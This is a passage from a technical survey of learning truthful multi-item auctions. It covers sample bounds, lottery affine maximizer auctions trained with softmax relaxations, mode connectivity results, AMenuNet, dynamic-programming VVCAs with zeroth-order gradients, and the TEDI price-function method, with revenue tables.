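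For mixed bundling auctions without reserve prices, the number of samples required does not depend on the number of bidders or items. On any bid profile, revenue never falls as the boost rises to a certain point and never rises after it, so tuning this one parameter leaves little room for overfitting. The table shows how the required number of samples grows for the larger classes, omitting constants. The last column gives the 2017 formula's values for three bidders and ten items, which are useful only for comparing the classes.

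| Class | 2016 bound | 2017 bound | 2017 formula, n = 3 and m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed bundling with reserve prices | m³ log n | m(m + log n) | 111 |
| VVCA | about m·n^(3m) | n²·m·2^m·log n | 101,000 |
| λ-auction and AMA | about m·n^(3m) | n^(m+1)·m·log n | 1.9 million |

All the bounds also grow with (U/ε)², where U is the highest possible revenue and ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The 2017 bounds are much lower than the earlier ones for VVCAs and AMAs, but they still grow exponentially with the number of items. The 2016 examples show that no analysis covering every prior can avoid this exponential growth.

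A seller can reduce the number of samples needed by boosting fewer allocations. Balcan and colleagues show that if the seller chooses in advance which k allocations to boost, this number grows as nm(n + k) log n. With three bidders and ten items, boosting 50 allocations instead of all of them reduces it by a factor of almost 20,000. Boosting more allocations can raise revenue on the samples but makes the measured revenue less reliable. The 2017 paper therefore suggests subtracting the possible error from each candidate auction's measured revenue and choosing the auction with the highest result.

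These bounds matter most to a seller whose only samples are records of past bidders, whereas a researcher who assumes a prior such as U[0,1] can draw as many samples as computing power allows. The bounds hold even for the worst possible prior, so a seller facing a more regular one may need far fewer samples.

### The length of the allocation list

Even with unlimited samples, the full list of (n+1)^m allocations becomes too long to search as the number of items grows. With three bidders and ten items, it has 1,048,576 entries. Scoring each entry with all three bidders, and again without each of them, means computing over 4 million scores per sample. Measuring the revenue of one set of parameters on 100,000 samples therefore takes about 420 billion scores. Testing every combination of two possible values per boost would require repeating that measurement 2^1,048,576 times.

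VVCAs need only about 3,000 boost terms here, but they still choose from the same million allocations. Mixed bundling auctions are easier to tune but cannot favor one way of splitting the items over another.

The searches also left out lotteries. In 2016, Balcan and colleagues justified this by arguing that bidders may find the outcome of a lottery unfair, that lotteries are harder to understand, and that, to their knowledge, nobody used such auctions in practice. A seller who wants lotteries cannot list them all, because there are infinitely many, so the seller has to find good allocations as well as good weights and boosts.

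## Training weights, boosts and lotteries by gradient descent

The *lottery AMA*, which Curry and colleagues first released in 2022, starts with a list of a few thousand random lotteries over allocations and adjusts the lotteries, boosts and weights together by gradient descent. The seller no longer has to list every way of handing out the items, and an auction with several bidders can use lotteries.

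### A list of lotteries that training can change

The seller fixes the length of the list before training, usually at 2,048 or 4,096 allocations. For each allocation and each item, the method stores one score per bidder and one for "no one". A softmax turns an item's scores into probabilities, and the probability of "no one" is the chance that the item stays unsold. If the scores for item x are 3 for bidder 1, 0 for bidder 2 and 0 for no one, the probabilities are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Raising the first score to 8 makes bidder 1's probability 0.9993, so training can come very close to a deterministic allocation.

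RegretNet keeps its allocations feasible in the same way, but its network computes the scores from the bids, whereas the scores in a lottery AMA are fixed before the bids arrive.

Unit-demand bidders need a second limit, because no bidder should get more than one item. For them, the method stores two tables of positive numbers. It scales one table so that each bidder's entries add up to 1, and the other so that each item's entries add up to 1. The probability that a bidder gets an item is the smaller of the two corresponding entries, which respects both limits.

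With three bidders and ten items, each allocation has 40 scores and one boost, so a list of 4,096 allocations has about 168,000 parameters. Scoring this list takes 1/256 of the computation needed to score the full list of deterministic allocations.

### Replacing the maximum with a weighted average

An AMA takes a maximum when it picks the winning allocation A*, and again for each bidder when it computes max Oᵢ. These maximums cause the drops in revenue that mislead gradient-based search.

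During training, Curry and colleagues replace every maximum with a softmax average. Allocation A gets a share q(A) proportional to e^(cW(A)), where W(A) is its affine welfare and c is a positive constant. When bidder i is absent, its share rᵢ(A) is proportional to e^(cOᵢ(A)). Bidder i's softened payment is

p̃ᵢ = (1/wᵢ) [Σ rᵢ(A)Oᵢ(A) − Σ q(A)Oᵢ(A)],

where both sums run over the whole list. This is the ordinary AMA payment with averages in place of the two exact terms. As c grows, the softened payment approaches the exact one.

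Each training step draws 32,768 bid profiles from the prior and computes the softened payments. The loss, which training minimizes, is minus the average total payment. Software calculates how the loss responds to each parameter, and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, adjusts them all. Every step uses new profiles, about 295 million over 9,000 steps, so the auction cannot overfit a small fixed sample.

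A one-item auction shows how large the softmax error can be. Two bidders bid 0.8 and 0.7, both weights are 1, there are no boosts, and the list contains only two allocations: selling the item to bidder 1 or selling it to bidder 2. In the exact auction, bidder 1 wins and pays 0.7.

With c = 10, the two allocations score 0.8 and 0.7, so their shares are in the ratio e⁸ to e⁷, or 73% to 27%. O₁ is 0 if bidder 1 gets the item and 0.7 if bidder 2 does. The second sum in bidder 1's payment is therefore 0.269 × 0.7 = 0.188. Without bidder 1, the sale to bidder 2 gets a share of 99.9%, which makes the first sum 0.699. Bidder 1 pays the difference, 0.511.

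| | Exact auction | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's share of the item | 1 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Bidder 1 pays | 0.7 | 0.511 | 0.69997 |
| Bidder 2 pays | 0 | 0.215 | 0.00004 |
| Revenue | 0.7 | 0.726 | 0.70000 |

At c = 10, each payment is off by about 0.2, though the errors partly cancel in the total. At c = 100, the errors are negligible in this example, but they grow if many allocations score almost as well as the winner. If one rival allocation scores 0.1 less than the winner, the winner's share at c = 100 is 99.995%. With 4,095 such rivals, it falls to 84%.

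Softening gives training a slope to follow, which matters more than the error it introduces. In the earlier two-item example, revenue rises to 1.5 as the bundle boost approaches 0.5, then drops to 1.0. The table compares exact revenue with softened revenue at c = 100.

| Bundle boost | Exact revenue | Softened revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.300 | 1.300 |
| 0.45 | 1.400 | 1.397 |
| 0.47 | 1.440 | 1.419 |
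| 0.49 | 1.480 | 1.351 |
| 0.51 | 1.000 | 1.140 |
| 0.55 | 1.000 | 1.004 |

The exact slope is 2 right up to the drop, so it doesn't show that the drop is near. Softened revenue starts to fall at a boost of about 0.47, so gradient steps from a lower boost stop there. Averaged over many samples, the softened slopes therefore include the revenue lost when allocations switch. Softened revenue can still have several peaks, so the result depends on where training starts.

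*Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* shows that with L allocations on the list, the softmax average falls short of the true maximum by at most L/(e·c), where e is about 2.718. For 4,096 allocations and c = 100, this bound is 15, which is too large to be useful when values lie between 0 and 1. A standard argument from information theory gives a tighter bound of ln(L)/c, or 0.083. The paper's bound on the gap between softened and exact revenue also grows in proportion to the length of the list, so it guarantees nothing at the settings researchers use.

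### Two meanings of "temperature"

Papers differ on whether a higher "temperature" makes a softmax sharper or smoother. In the 2023 version of Curry and colleagues' paper, the softmax becomes exact as the temperature approaches 0, and the inverse of the temperature is 100. The 2022 version has the same formula but gives the temperature itself as 100, which, taken literally, would give all allocations almost equal shares. Duan and colleagues multiply the scores by the temperature, so their softmax becomes exact as the temperature grows, and they set the temperature to 500.

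The settings correspond to 100 and 500 for the constant c used here. Even these numbers are comparable only if values are on the same scale, since multiplying every value and boost by 10 changes the shares in the same way as multiplying c by 10.

### Why imperfect training cannot make the auction untruthful

When training ends, the seller replaces the softmax with an exact maximum and runs an ordinary AMA with the learned parameters. Every AMA is truthful, so if training stops too early, gets stuck or uses the wrong prior, the seller loses revenue but bidders still have no reason to lie. In RegretNet, by contrast, poor training can leave bidders with more to gain from lying.

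The exact maximum must be restored because the softened auction is not truthful. In the one-item example with c = 10, bidder 1 gets a utility of 0.074 by honestly bidding 0.8. Bidding 1 instead would raise their share of the item to 95% and their utility to 0.096. This incentive to misreport does no harm during training, which uses simulated valuations rather than bids from people who could exploit the rule.

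### Revenue in the experiments

Curry and colleagues measured the revenue of the exact auctions on 100,000 test profiles. Bidders had identical priors in every setting, so the weights stayed at 1 and training adjusted only the lotteries and boosts.

One setting was designed to reward lotteries. Two unit-demand bidders compete for four items, and each bidder's valuation is one of five random points, scaled by a method from earlier theory on selling lotteries. Across eight random starting points, lottery AMAs earned 2.06 on average and deterministic AMAs earned 0.842. The worst lottery run earned 1.87, more than the best deterministic run's 1.462.

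The averages overstate how much lotteries raise revenue here. All the deterministic runs had the same allocations and differed only in their boosts, yet their revenue ranged from 0.627 to 1.462, so most of them must have ended far from the best boosts. The best run with lotteries earned 48% more than the best deterministic run, and a better search over deterministic AMAs might narrow the gap further.

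For two additive bidders and two items with values drawn from U[0,1], the trained auction earned 0.868 and used no lotteries, although it could have. Its boosts followed the pattern of a mixed bundling auction with reserve prices. They were higher when one bidder got both items than when each bidder got one, higher still when one item stayed unsold, and highest when both stayed unsold. Nobody has proved that the optimal auction for this prior also uses no lotteries, since the theorems of Okada and Mikami require higher values or a forced sale.

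The larger test had three additive bidders and ten U[0,1] items. A trained AMA with a list of 4,096 allocations earned 5.345, compared with 5.31 for separate Myerson auctions and 5.009 for selling everything as one bundle. The gain over separate auctions is only 0.6%, but it is well beyond the sampling error of a few thousandths. Because the bidders share a prior, the separate auctions together are also an AMA, but reproducing them requires the full list of more than a million allocations, far more than the trained AMA used.

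RegretNet earned 5.541 in the same setting, with regret of 0.002. Duan and colleagues later trained an AMA that earned 5.590, so AMAs can earn as much as RegretNet did, but the first method failed to find ones that do. In their 2022 version, Curry and colleagues had thought the affine restriction was the most likely reason for RegretNet's lead.

With five bidders and ten items, several attempts to train a lottery AMA failed to beat separate Myerson auctions. The separate auctions are themselves an AMA, so the failure isn't evidence of a limit of the affine class. Reproducing them would take a list of 6¹⁰ allocations, about 60 million, so the list may have been too short, or training may have used it badly.

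A smaller case suggests that training was at least part of the problem. When Duan and colleagues ran the lottery AMA as a baseline on five bidders and five items, it earned 2.853, less than VCG's 3.332. Their own network earned 3.392 with at most 1,024 allocations, so a short list was enough to beat VCG. They may not have tuned the baseline as carefully as its inventors would have, but a result below VCG is hard to explain except by poor training.

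### Most of the list goes unused

After training, Curry and colleagues counted an allocation as used if it won for even one of the 100,000 test profiles.

| Setting | Allocations at the start | Used after training | Deterministic allocations that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, unit-demand, lotteries | 2,048 | 8–15 | 20 |
| Four items, unit-demand, deterministic | 20 | 6–9 | 20 |
| Two bidders, two U[0,1] items | 4,096 | 7–10 | 9 |
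| Three bidders, ten U[0,1] items | 4,096 | 58–64 | 1,048,576 |

The figure of 20 excludes the option of selling nothing. A seller can therefore delete almost the entire list after training and publish what remains. Bidders could read the rules of the two-item auction in a short table, whereas RegretNet's rules are spread across the parameters of two neural networks.

Earlier theory attributes much of the revenue advantage of lotteries to the number of options they allow. But in the setting built to reward lotteries, the trained auctions used at most 15 allocations, fewer than the 20 deterministic ones available, so their advantage there came from which allocations they offered rather than how many.

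One reason allocations stay unused is the softmax. An allocation affects the softened payments roughly in proportion to its share, so an allocation that scores badly on every sample gets almost no gradient. At c = 100, an allocation that scores 0.2 below the winner has a share of about two billionths. *Efficient Learning of Discrete-Continuous Computation Graphs* (2023) describes the same effect in other networks that choose between options, where options with small probabilities get small gradients and learning can stall on a plateau. The softmax can be only part of the explanation for the lottery AMA, because Adam enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are small.

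### How much depends on the starting values

If low-scoring allocations rarely recover, the random starting values should largely decide which allocations survive. Curry and colleagues tested this by training again from the same starting values with different random samples. They divided the number of allocations used in both runs by the number used in either, and got 0.64, 0.67 and 0.82, so mostly the same entries survived. Runs from different starting values had no overlap, but this is less informative, since two small selections from thousands of interchangeable entries would rarely overlap anyway.

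In a second test, the researchers kept only the allocations used by their best auction, reset them to their values before training, and trained this short list on four new streams of samples. For comparison, they trained four lists of the same length, starting from new random values.

| Setting | "Winning" starting values, mean revenue | Random starting values, mean revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, two U[0,1] items | 0.870 | 0.772 |
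| Four items, unit-demand | 1.836 | 1.197 |

In the two-item setting, the winning values did as well as the full list of 4,096. Random short lists with the same number of parameters earned less than the 0.833 that separate Myerson auctions would earn. A short list can therefore represent a good auction, but training seldom finds it from an arbitrary start. The long list helps by supplying many starting points, a few of which are good.

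The researchers compare this to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that a large neural network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone from the same starting values. The name has nothing to do with lotteries as allocations.

The unit-demand results fit this idea less well. Training from the winning starting values gave revenue of 1.836, less than the 1.87 from the worst run with the full list, so the discarded allocations must have helped during training even though the final auction never used them. The seller also can't use this as a shortcut, because they have to train the full list first to find the winning starting values.

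### Paths between good auctions

A long list may also help by removing dead ends from the search, a possibility that Hertrich, Tao and Végh study in *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design*. They call two auctions *ε-mode-connected* if the parameters of one can change continuously into those of the other without revenue ever falling more than ε below the lower of the two auctions' revenues. If a poor local optimum is connected to the best auction in this way, there is a path between them along which revenue never falls more than ε below its starting level.

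Gradient descent can fail even with one bidder, one item and one price. Suppose the bidder's value is between 0 and 0.483 with probability 72.5%, and between 0.817 and 1 with probability 27.5%, spread evenly within each range. A price of 1/3 earns 0.167 and a price of 0.817 earns 0.225. Between these prices, revenue falls to 0.133 at a price of 0.483, where the seller has lost all the low-value buyers but still charges the others little. A search that starts from a low price therefore gets stuck at 1/3.

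Two spare options remove the valley. Halfway along the new path, the seller offers the whole item for 0.575, a 50% chance of it for 0.167, or a 50% chance for 0.408. A bidder with a value above 0.817 buys the whole item, and one with a value between 1/3 and 0.483 buys the cheaper lottery. Nobody buys the lottery priced at 0.408. Revenue is 0.196, exactly the average of the revenues at the two peaks.

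This list has the same effect as tossing a coin to choose between the two original auctions. Each option combines one option from the first auction with one from the second, averaging their probabilities and prices. The buyer picks the combination of the options they would have chosen in each auction. Changing the coin's odds moves the seller gradually from one auction to the other, and revenue changes linearly between the revenues of the two auctions.

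If each auction uses r options, there are r² combinations, so the list needs at least r² entries. The seller must first turn the unused entries into copies of used ones. This loses no revenue, because an unused entry moving in a straight line toward a used one never scores above the winner. The same construction works for an AMA if all weights are 1. The affine welfare of a combined allocation is the average of the two original allocations' scores, so the combination of the two original winners wins, both with all bidders present and with one absent. Each bidder's payment is therefore also the average of the two original payments.

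The first theorem for AMAs follows from this count. Suppose at most √L of the L allocations on an auction's list ever win, counting the allocation that sells nothing and the winners when a bidder is absent. Any two such auctions are connected by a path with no loss of revenue. If there are n bidders and other allocations win with probability at most ε/n, revenue may fall by up to ε along the path. Here values are scaled so that each bidder's values add up to at most 1.

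For a list of 4,096, the limit is 64, and the experiments with three bidders and ten items used 58 to 64 allocations. That seems to be just within the limit, but it is unclear whether the count included allocations that win only when a bidder is absent. The smaller experiments were well within the limit.

A second theorem drops the assumption that few allocations win, but needs an enormous list. For n bidders and m items, any two AMAs with weights of 1 are ε-mode-connected if the list has at least

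⌈16n³/ε²⌉^(2nm)

allocations and ε is at most 1/4. This holds for every prior, including correlated ones. For two bidders, two items and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 × 10³², whereas the experiments used 4,096.

As with one-bidder menus, the proof rounds the probabilities to a grid, which leaves few enough distinct allocations for the first argument to apply. Rounding alone could lose a lot of revenue, because when scores are close it might make an allocation with a much higher boost win. For given scores, the seller's revenue falls as the winning allocation's boost rises. The proof therefore also shrinks all the boosts slightly by the same proportion, which favors allocations with low boosts.

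Hertrich and colleagues stress that their results do not prove that gradient descent succeeds. A path may exist without the gradient pointing along it. For instance, exact revenue stays constant while unused entries turn into copies of used ones, so its gradient does not push training in that direction. The first theorem also assumes that few allocations win and does not explain why training produces such auctions. Both theorems fix the weights at 1, and the authors leave auctions with trainable weights to future work.

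The lottery experiments show that training can miss these paths. In the unit-demand setting, the final auctions used at most 15 of 2,048 allocations, well below the limit of 45, so the first theorem's condition appears to hold. Yet revenue ranged from 1.87 to 2.158 depending on the starting values. A path from the worst run to the best presumably existed, but 9,000 steps of gradient descent did not follow it. The paper recommends lengthening the list and training again when the result is poor, although a longer list makes each step slower.

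## Scaling to larger auctions

The lottery AMA stores separate numbers for each allocation on its list, and with five bidders and ten items it never beat selling each item in its own Myerson auction. Later methods either generate the list with a neural network or use no list.

### A network that produces the auction

AMenuNet, the network in Duan and colleagues' 2023 paper, computes the allocation list, the weights and the boosts from descriptions of the bidders and items. Training adjusts the network rather than each entry separately, so one adjustment can improve many allocations.

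Each description is a row of numbers. In a *contextual* auction, the numbers represent public facts about a bidder or an item, such as an advertiser's line of business. If there are no such facts, each bidder and item has an identity number, which the network converts into 16 numbers learned during training. The network never receives the bids, so the auction is truthful as long as bidders cannot get better terms by changing their own descriptions.

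The network uses a grid with one column per item, one row per bidder and an extra row for "nobody". Each cell starts with the numbers for its bidder and its item side by side, and the same small network processes every cell. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then relates the cells in each row to one another, and a second does the same for each column. Each cell also receives an average over the whole grid. The network repeats these steps three or five times.

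If the list has s allocations, each cell ends up with 2s + 1 numbers:

- One number per allocation becomes a probability. For each item, a softmax down the column gives the chance that each bidder, or nobody, gets it.
- One number per allocation goes toward that allocation's boost. The network adds these numbers up over the grid, and a small final network turns the sums into boosts.
- One number goes toward the bidder's weight. The network averages it across the bidder's row and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. This limit rules out no auctions, because the seller can rescale all weights and boosts together.

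The transformers and the small networks have the same number of parameters however many bidders or items there are. Swapping two bidders' descriptions and bids swaps what they get and pay. Training uses the same softened payments as the lottery AMA, but the final auction uses exact maximums.

### What AMenuNet earns

The table shows average revenue for additive bidders with U[0,1] values. RegretNet and its transformer-based relative CITransNet both have average regret below 0.005, so they are only approximately truthful.

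| Bidders and items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | Lottery AMA | AMenuNet | RegretNet | CITransNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 1.6645 | 2.0755 | 2.2354 | 2.2768 | 2.3390 | 2.3788 |
| 3 and 10 | 5.0002 | 5.3141 | 5.3450 | 5.5896 | 5.5410 | 5.9191 |
| 5 and 5 | 3.3319 | 3.3566 | 2.8527 | 3.3916 | 3.4260 | 3.4759 |

AMenuNet earned more than every other truthful method in the table. Its lead over separate Myerson auctions was 9.7% with two bidders, 5.2% with three and 1.0% with five. With more bidders, competition already pushes prices up, so there is less to gain from better rules.

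Duan and colleagues also tested contextual auctions. In one setting, each bidder's value for each item is drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum determined by the public descriptions. With three bidders and ten items, AMenuNet earned 2.901, separate Myerson auctions earned 2.795 and CITransNet earned 2.918. The Myerson auctions use the exact prior for each description, whereas AMenuNet learned only from samples.

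In another setting with two items, bidders who place a high value on one item place a low value on the other. With four bidders, AMenuNet earned 6.5% more revenue than separate auctions, but with seven it earned only 0.3% more.

Duan and colleagues tested AMenuNet in three settings with known optimal auctions. It earned 99.6% of the optimal revenue with three bidders and one item, and 98.4% and 99.7% in two settings with one bidder and two items. The first optimum is a second-price auction with a reserve price, which is an AMA. With one bidder, an AMA with a long enough list can come arbitrarily close to any truthful auction. The small shortfalls must therefore come from training or from the length of the list. Duan and colleagues present the results as evidence that AMenuNet comes close even when the optimal auction is not an AMA, but none of these settings has an optimum that AMAs cannot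 approximate.

### Which parts matter

Duan and colleagues trained versions of AMenuNet with one part removed or replaced. The table's first two columns use the setting with limits on values, the next two use the setting where a high value for one item goes with a low value for the other, and the last two use U[0,1] values. The headings give the numbers of bidders and items.

| Version | Limits, 2 and 2 | Limits, 2 and 10 | Opposed, 3 and 2 | Opposed, 5 and 2 | U[0,1], 2 and 3 | U[0,1], 3 and 10 |
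|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMenuNet | 0.4293 | 2.3815 | 0.6197 | 0.7548 | 1.3107 | 5.5896 |
| All weights equal to 1 | 0.4209 | 2.3848 | 0.6141 | 0.7010 | 1.2784 | 5.5873 |
| No boosts | 0.3701 | 2.2229 | 0.3892 | 0.3363 | 1.2140 | 5.4145 |
| Full list of deterministic allocations | 0.3633 | too large | 0.5945 | 0.7465 | 1.2758 | too large |
| Ordinary network instead of transformers | 0.4124 | 2.3416 | 0.5720 | 0.6963 | 1.2524 | 5.0262 |

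Removing the boosts reduced revenue the most in four of the six columns, by 55% in the worst case. The 55% drop overstates how much the auction depends on boosts, because VCG, which also has none, earns 0.664 in the same setting, almost twice as much as AMenuNet without boosts. The list had room for every deterministic allocation, so the network could have matched VCG but did not learn to.

In the first column, the version with the deterministic list earned 0.363, although separate Myerson auctions earn 0.427 and are themselves AMAs that use only the nine deterministic allocations. This version was therefore poorly trained, and a comparison with it is weak evidence about the value of lotteries. In the setting with limits on values, lotteries made up a growing share of AMenuNet's own lists, from 1% with two bidders and two items to 54% with three bidders and ten items. In the U[0,1] auctions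 that Duan and colleagues examined, however, the ten allocations that won most often were all deterministic.

Duan and colleagues say that equal weights are optimal for U[0,1] values because the bidders are alike. But fixing the weights at 1 reduced revenue by 2.5% with two bidders and three items. Either adjustable weights make training easier, or the best AMA can treat identical bidders differently.

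### Auction sizes not seen in training

Because the network's size is fixed, a seller can train it on one auction and use it for another with more or fewer items. The next table shows two such networks in the setting with limits on values, always with two bidders.

| Items | Separate Myerson auctions | Trained on two items | Trained on five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4265 | 0.4380 | 0.1212 |
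| 5 | 1.0700 | 1.0503 | 1.1013 |
| 10 | 2.1398 | 2.0935 | 2.2034 |

The network trained on five items earned 3% more than separate auctions when the seller had ten items. A network trained on ten items earned even more, 2.394. When the seller had only two items, the network trained on five earned less than a third of what separate auctions earn.

Duan and colleagues also varied the number of bidders in the setting with opposed values. With seven or more bidders, both networks they tested earned less than separate Myerson auctions, though the networks' auctions remain truthful at every size.

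### Finding the winner without a list

Duan and colleagues' 2024 paper drops both lotteries and the list. It uses virtual valuations combinatorial auctions (VVCAs), in which each boost is a sum of separate terms, one for each bidder. The method is called both OD-VVCA and ZFO-VVCA.

The separate terms make it possible to find the winner by *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Let M(i, S) be the highest score from giving exactly the items in S to the first i bidders. With only the first bidder, this is

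M(1, S) = w₁b₁(S) + c₁(S).

For each later bidder, the method tries every part B of S as that bidder's bundle and leaves the rest to the earlier bidders:

M(i, S) = max over B of [M(i − 1, S without B) + wᵢbᵢ(B) + cᵢ(B)].

After the last bidder, it picks the set S with the highest score and leaves any other items unsold. It then works backward through the stored choices to find which items each bidder gets.

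In the running example, bidder 1 values x at 0.9 and y at 0.2, and bidder 2 values x at 0.3 and y at 0.7. The stored scores below use weights of 1 and a boost of 0.4 for giving both items to one bidder.

| Items sold | Best score with bidder 1 only | Best score with both bidders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| y | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| x and y | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last score comes from giving y to bidder 2 and adding the stored 0.9 for giving x to bidder 1. The method never has to recompute how the earlier bidders would divide the remaining items.

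For each new bidder, every item can stay outside S, go to an earlier bidder, or go to the new one. The method therefore needs about n·3^m steps for n bidders and m items, and its memory use grows as n·2^m. With 30 bidders and five items, it compares about 7,000 options instead of the full list of 28.6 million allocations. With three bidders and ten items, it compares about 118,000 instead of just over a million.

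The computation triples with each extra item but grows little with extra bidders. With 20 items, each bidder after the first would require 3.5 billion comparisons. The largest auctions that Duan and colleagues tested had ten items.

To compute the payments, the method repeats the same calculation, leaving out a different bidder each time. With n bidders, this makes n + 1 runs in total for every sampled bid profile, and graphics processors can handle many profiles in parallel.

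### Separating the smooth part of revenue from the jumps

The softmax average that Curry and colleagues use to smooth the jumps in revenue needs the score of every allocation, which dynamic programming avoids computing. Duan and colleagues instead split revenue into two parts. A bidder's payment is the value of what they get minus their utility, so

pᵢ = vᵢ(A*) − (1/wᵢ) [W(A*) − max Oᵢ].

Revenue is therefore the bidders' total value minus their total utility. Total utility changes continuously because it depends only on maximum scores, which change gradually even when the winner changes. Total value stays constant until the winner changes, then jumps.

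In the running example, total utility falls steadily from 1.1 with no bundle boost to 0.1 at a boost of 0.5, where total value drops from 1.6 to 1.1.

The method can compute the slope of total utility directly, which is called a *first-order* gradient. The slope of total value is zero wherever it exists, so the method estimates the effect of the jumps by trying random changes. If θ stands for all the parameters and Z(θ) for total value, it draws random numbers ε from a normal distribution, one for each parameter, and averages

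[Z(θ + σε) − Z(θ)] ε / σ

over several draws. This is a *zeroth-order* gradient estimate, because it uses only values of the function. It gives the slope of a blurred version of Z, and σ controls the amount of blurring. Duan and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.01 and eight draws per step.

Suppose the boost in the example is 0.49 and only the boost varies. Random changes with σ = 0.01 push it past 0.5 about 16% of the time, and the blurred total value has a slope of −12. Lower utility adds only 2 to revenue per unit of boost, so the search reduces the boost. The two effects cancel at a boost of about 0.479, where revenue is 1.46, close to the peak of 1.5.

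The same random changes could estimate the slope of revenue as a whole, but computing revenue takes n + 1 runs of the dynamic program, while computing total value takes only one. With 30 bidders and eight draws, splitting revenue reduces the extra runs per profile from 248 to eight.

### Results with many bidders

The next table compares the VVCA method with AMenuNet and with a version that follows only the first-order gradient. In the "unequal" settings, bidder 1's value for each item is uniform on [0,1], bidder 2's is uniform on [0,2], and so on.

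| Bidders and items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | First-order VVCA | Full VVCA method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10, U[0,1] | 5.003 | 5.314 | 5.599 | 5.788 | 5.823 |
| 10 and 5, U[0,1] | 4.089 | 4.087 | 3.816 | 4.111 | 4.083 |
| 5 and 10, unequal | 20.16 | 22.98 | 21.79 | 23.15 | 24.43 |
| 10 and 5, unequal | 26.80 | 28.59 | 27.42 | 28.44 | 28.97 |
| 30 and 5, unequal | 105.4 | 108.4 | 88.2 | 107.9 | 108.3 |

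For unequal bidders, the figures for separate auctions come from integrating Myerson's formula. Duan and colleagues report lower figures of 17.97, 24.73 and 102.2, which cannot be right because they are below VCG revenue. With additive bidders, VCG is a separate second-price auction for each item, so Myerson's optimal auctions must earn at least as much.

In the corrected figures, the full method earns 6% more than separate auctions with five unequal bidders and 1% more with ten. With 30, the two earn about the same. Separate Myerson auctions are themselves VVCAs in these settings, so in the largest test the search found no VVCA clearly better than one already known.

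With three bidders and ten items, a VVCA earned 5.823, or 4% more than AMenuNet. Every VVCA is also an AMA, so an AMA can earn this much even without lotteries. The gap must therefore come from AMenuNet's short list of allocations or its training, not from the limits of the affine class. In the auctions with 30 bidders, a list of 4,096 allocations covers a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and AMenuNet earned 16% less than VCG.

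The zeroth-order estimate helps mainly when bidders differ. In two of the settings with unequal bidders, the first-order version's revenue rose and then fell during training, because it keeps reducing the bidders' utility without accounting for lost value. When bidders are alike, the first-order version sometimes does slightly better than the full method.

The full method takes longer to train. With three bidders and ten items, it took 6 hours, compared with 1 hour 20 minutes for AMenuNet. With 30 bidders and five items, the full method took 3 hours.

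### Price functions for goods in unlimited supply

Doing without a list is simpler if the seller can make as many copies of each good as buyers want. Menu compatibility is then not an issue, so the seller can design a separate menu for each buyer. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called TEDI for this case.

Suppose a single buyer values each of ten goods at 0 or 1 with equal probability. Charging 1 for each good is optimal and earns 5 on average. A menu must list all 1,024 bundles to express this rule, but a formula needs only ten prices. TEDI earned over 98% of the optimal revenue here, while the menu-learning network MenuNet earned 81.1%.

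TEDI replaces the menu with a function that gives a price for every lottery x, where x lists a buyer's chances of getting each good. The price can depend on the other buyers' bids, but not on the buyer's own. TEDI subtracts the function's value at x = 0, so the price of getting nothing is zero. The buyer receives the lottery with the highest utility.

The price function must be convex in x so that every local maximum of the buyer's utility is a global maximum and standard convex optimization can find the best lottery. Ma and colleagues prove that this requirement excludes no truthful mechanism. Their network guarantees convexity by repeatedly combining linear functions with positive multipliers and taking the largest in each group. Other small networks compute the multipliers from the rival bids.

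There are infinitely many lotteries to average over, so training cannot use an ordinary softmax. TEDI instead samples lotteries with a density proportional to e^(βu), where u is the buyer's utility and β is a positive constant. Changing the price function then affects expected revenue both by changing what buyers pay for the lotteries they already choose and by making them choose different ones. Ma and colleagues show that the second effect equals the covariance between revenue and the gradient of βu with respect to the parameters, summed over the buyers. TEDI can estimate both effects from sampled choices.

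For example, suppose a buyer values a good at 0.8, the price is 0.7 and β = 10. The buyer buys the good with probability 0.731. Raising the price increases expected revenue by 0.731 per unit of price from sales that still happen, but reduces it by 10 × 0.7 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 1.376 per unit from lost sales. The slope of expected revenue is therefore −0.645, so training lowers the price.

Drawing lotteries from scratch at every step would be slow, so TEDI starts with the lotteries from the previous step and moves them slightly toward higher utility, with some random noise. They are good starting points because the price function changes little between steps.

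In the tests with several buyers, the seller pays either a one-time cost to produce each good or a cost for every copy sold. The table shows average profit when values are drawn uniformly from [0,1]. Ma and colleagues adapted GemNet and the lottery AMA to this setting.

| Buyers and goods | Cost | TEDI | GemNet | Lottery AMA | Each good sold separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 1 per good | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.260 |
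| 3 and 10 | 1 per good | 1.729 | 1.481 | 1.205 | 1.302 |
| 3 and 30 | 1 per good | 5.877 | 5.202 | 5.129 | 3.906 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.5 per copy | 2.199 | 1.285 | 0.309 | 1.875 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.5 per copy | 7.314 | 4.683 | below 0 | 6.254 |

GemNet earned slightly more than TEDI with two goods, but TEDI earned the most in all the larger cases. When Ma and colleagues gave TEDI a fixed list of lotteries and kept the rest of the method, its profit in the second row fell from 1.729 to 1.422.

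Selling each good separately is an AMA in this setting, with a weight of 2 for every buyer, a boost of −1 for each copy sold and another −1 for each good produced. With three buyers and two goods, there are only 64 deterministic outcomes, so a short list could hold them all. An AMA can therefore earn 0.260, and the lottery AMA earned less with two goods because of poor training or a poor list. Ma and colleagues instead attribute its poor result to the limits of affine maximizers.

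With ten goods, the length of the list becomes an obstacle. Each of three buyers can receive any of 1,024 bundles, so there are over a billion joint outcomes. If the only cost is 0.5 per copy, the seller's problem splits into three separate one-buyer problems, but an AMA still has to list combinations of all three buyers' bundles.

### Boost functions over all lotteries

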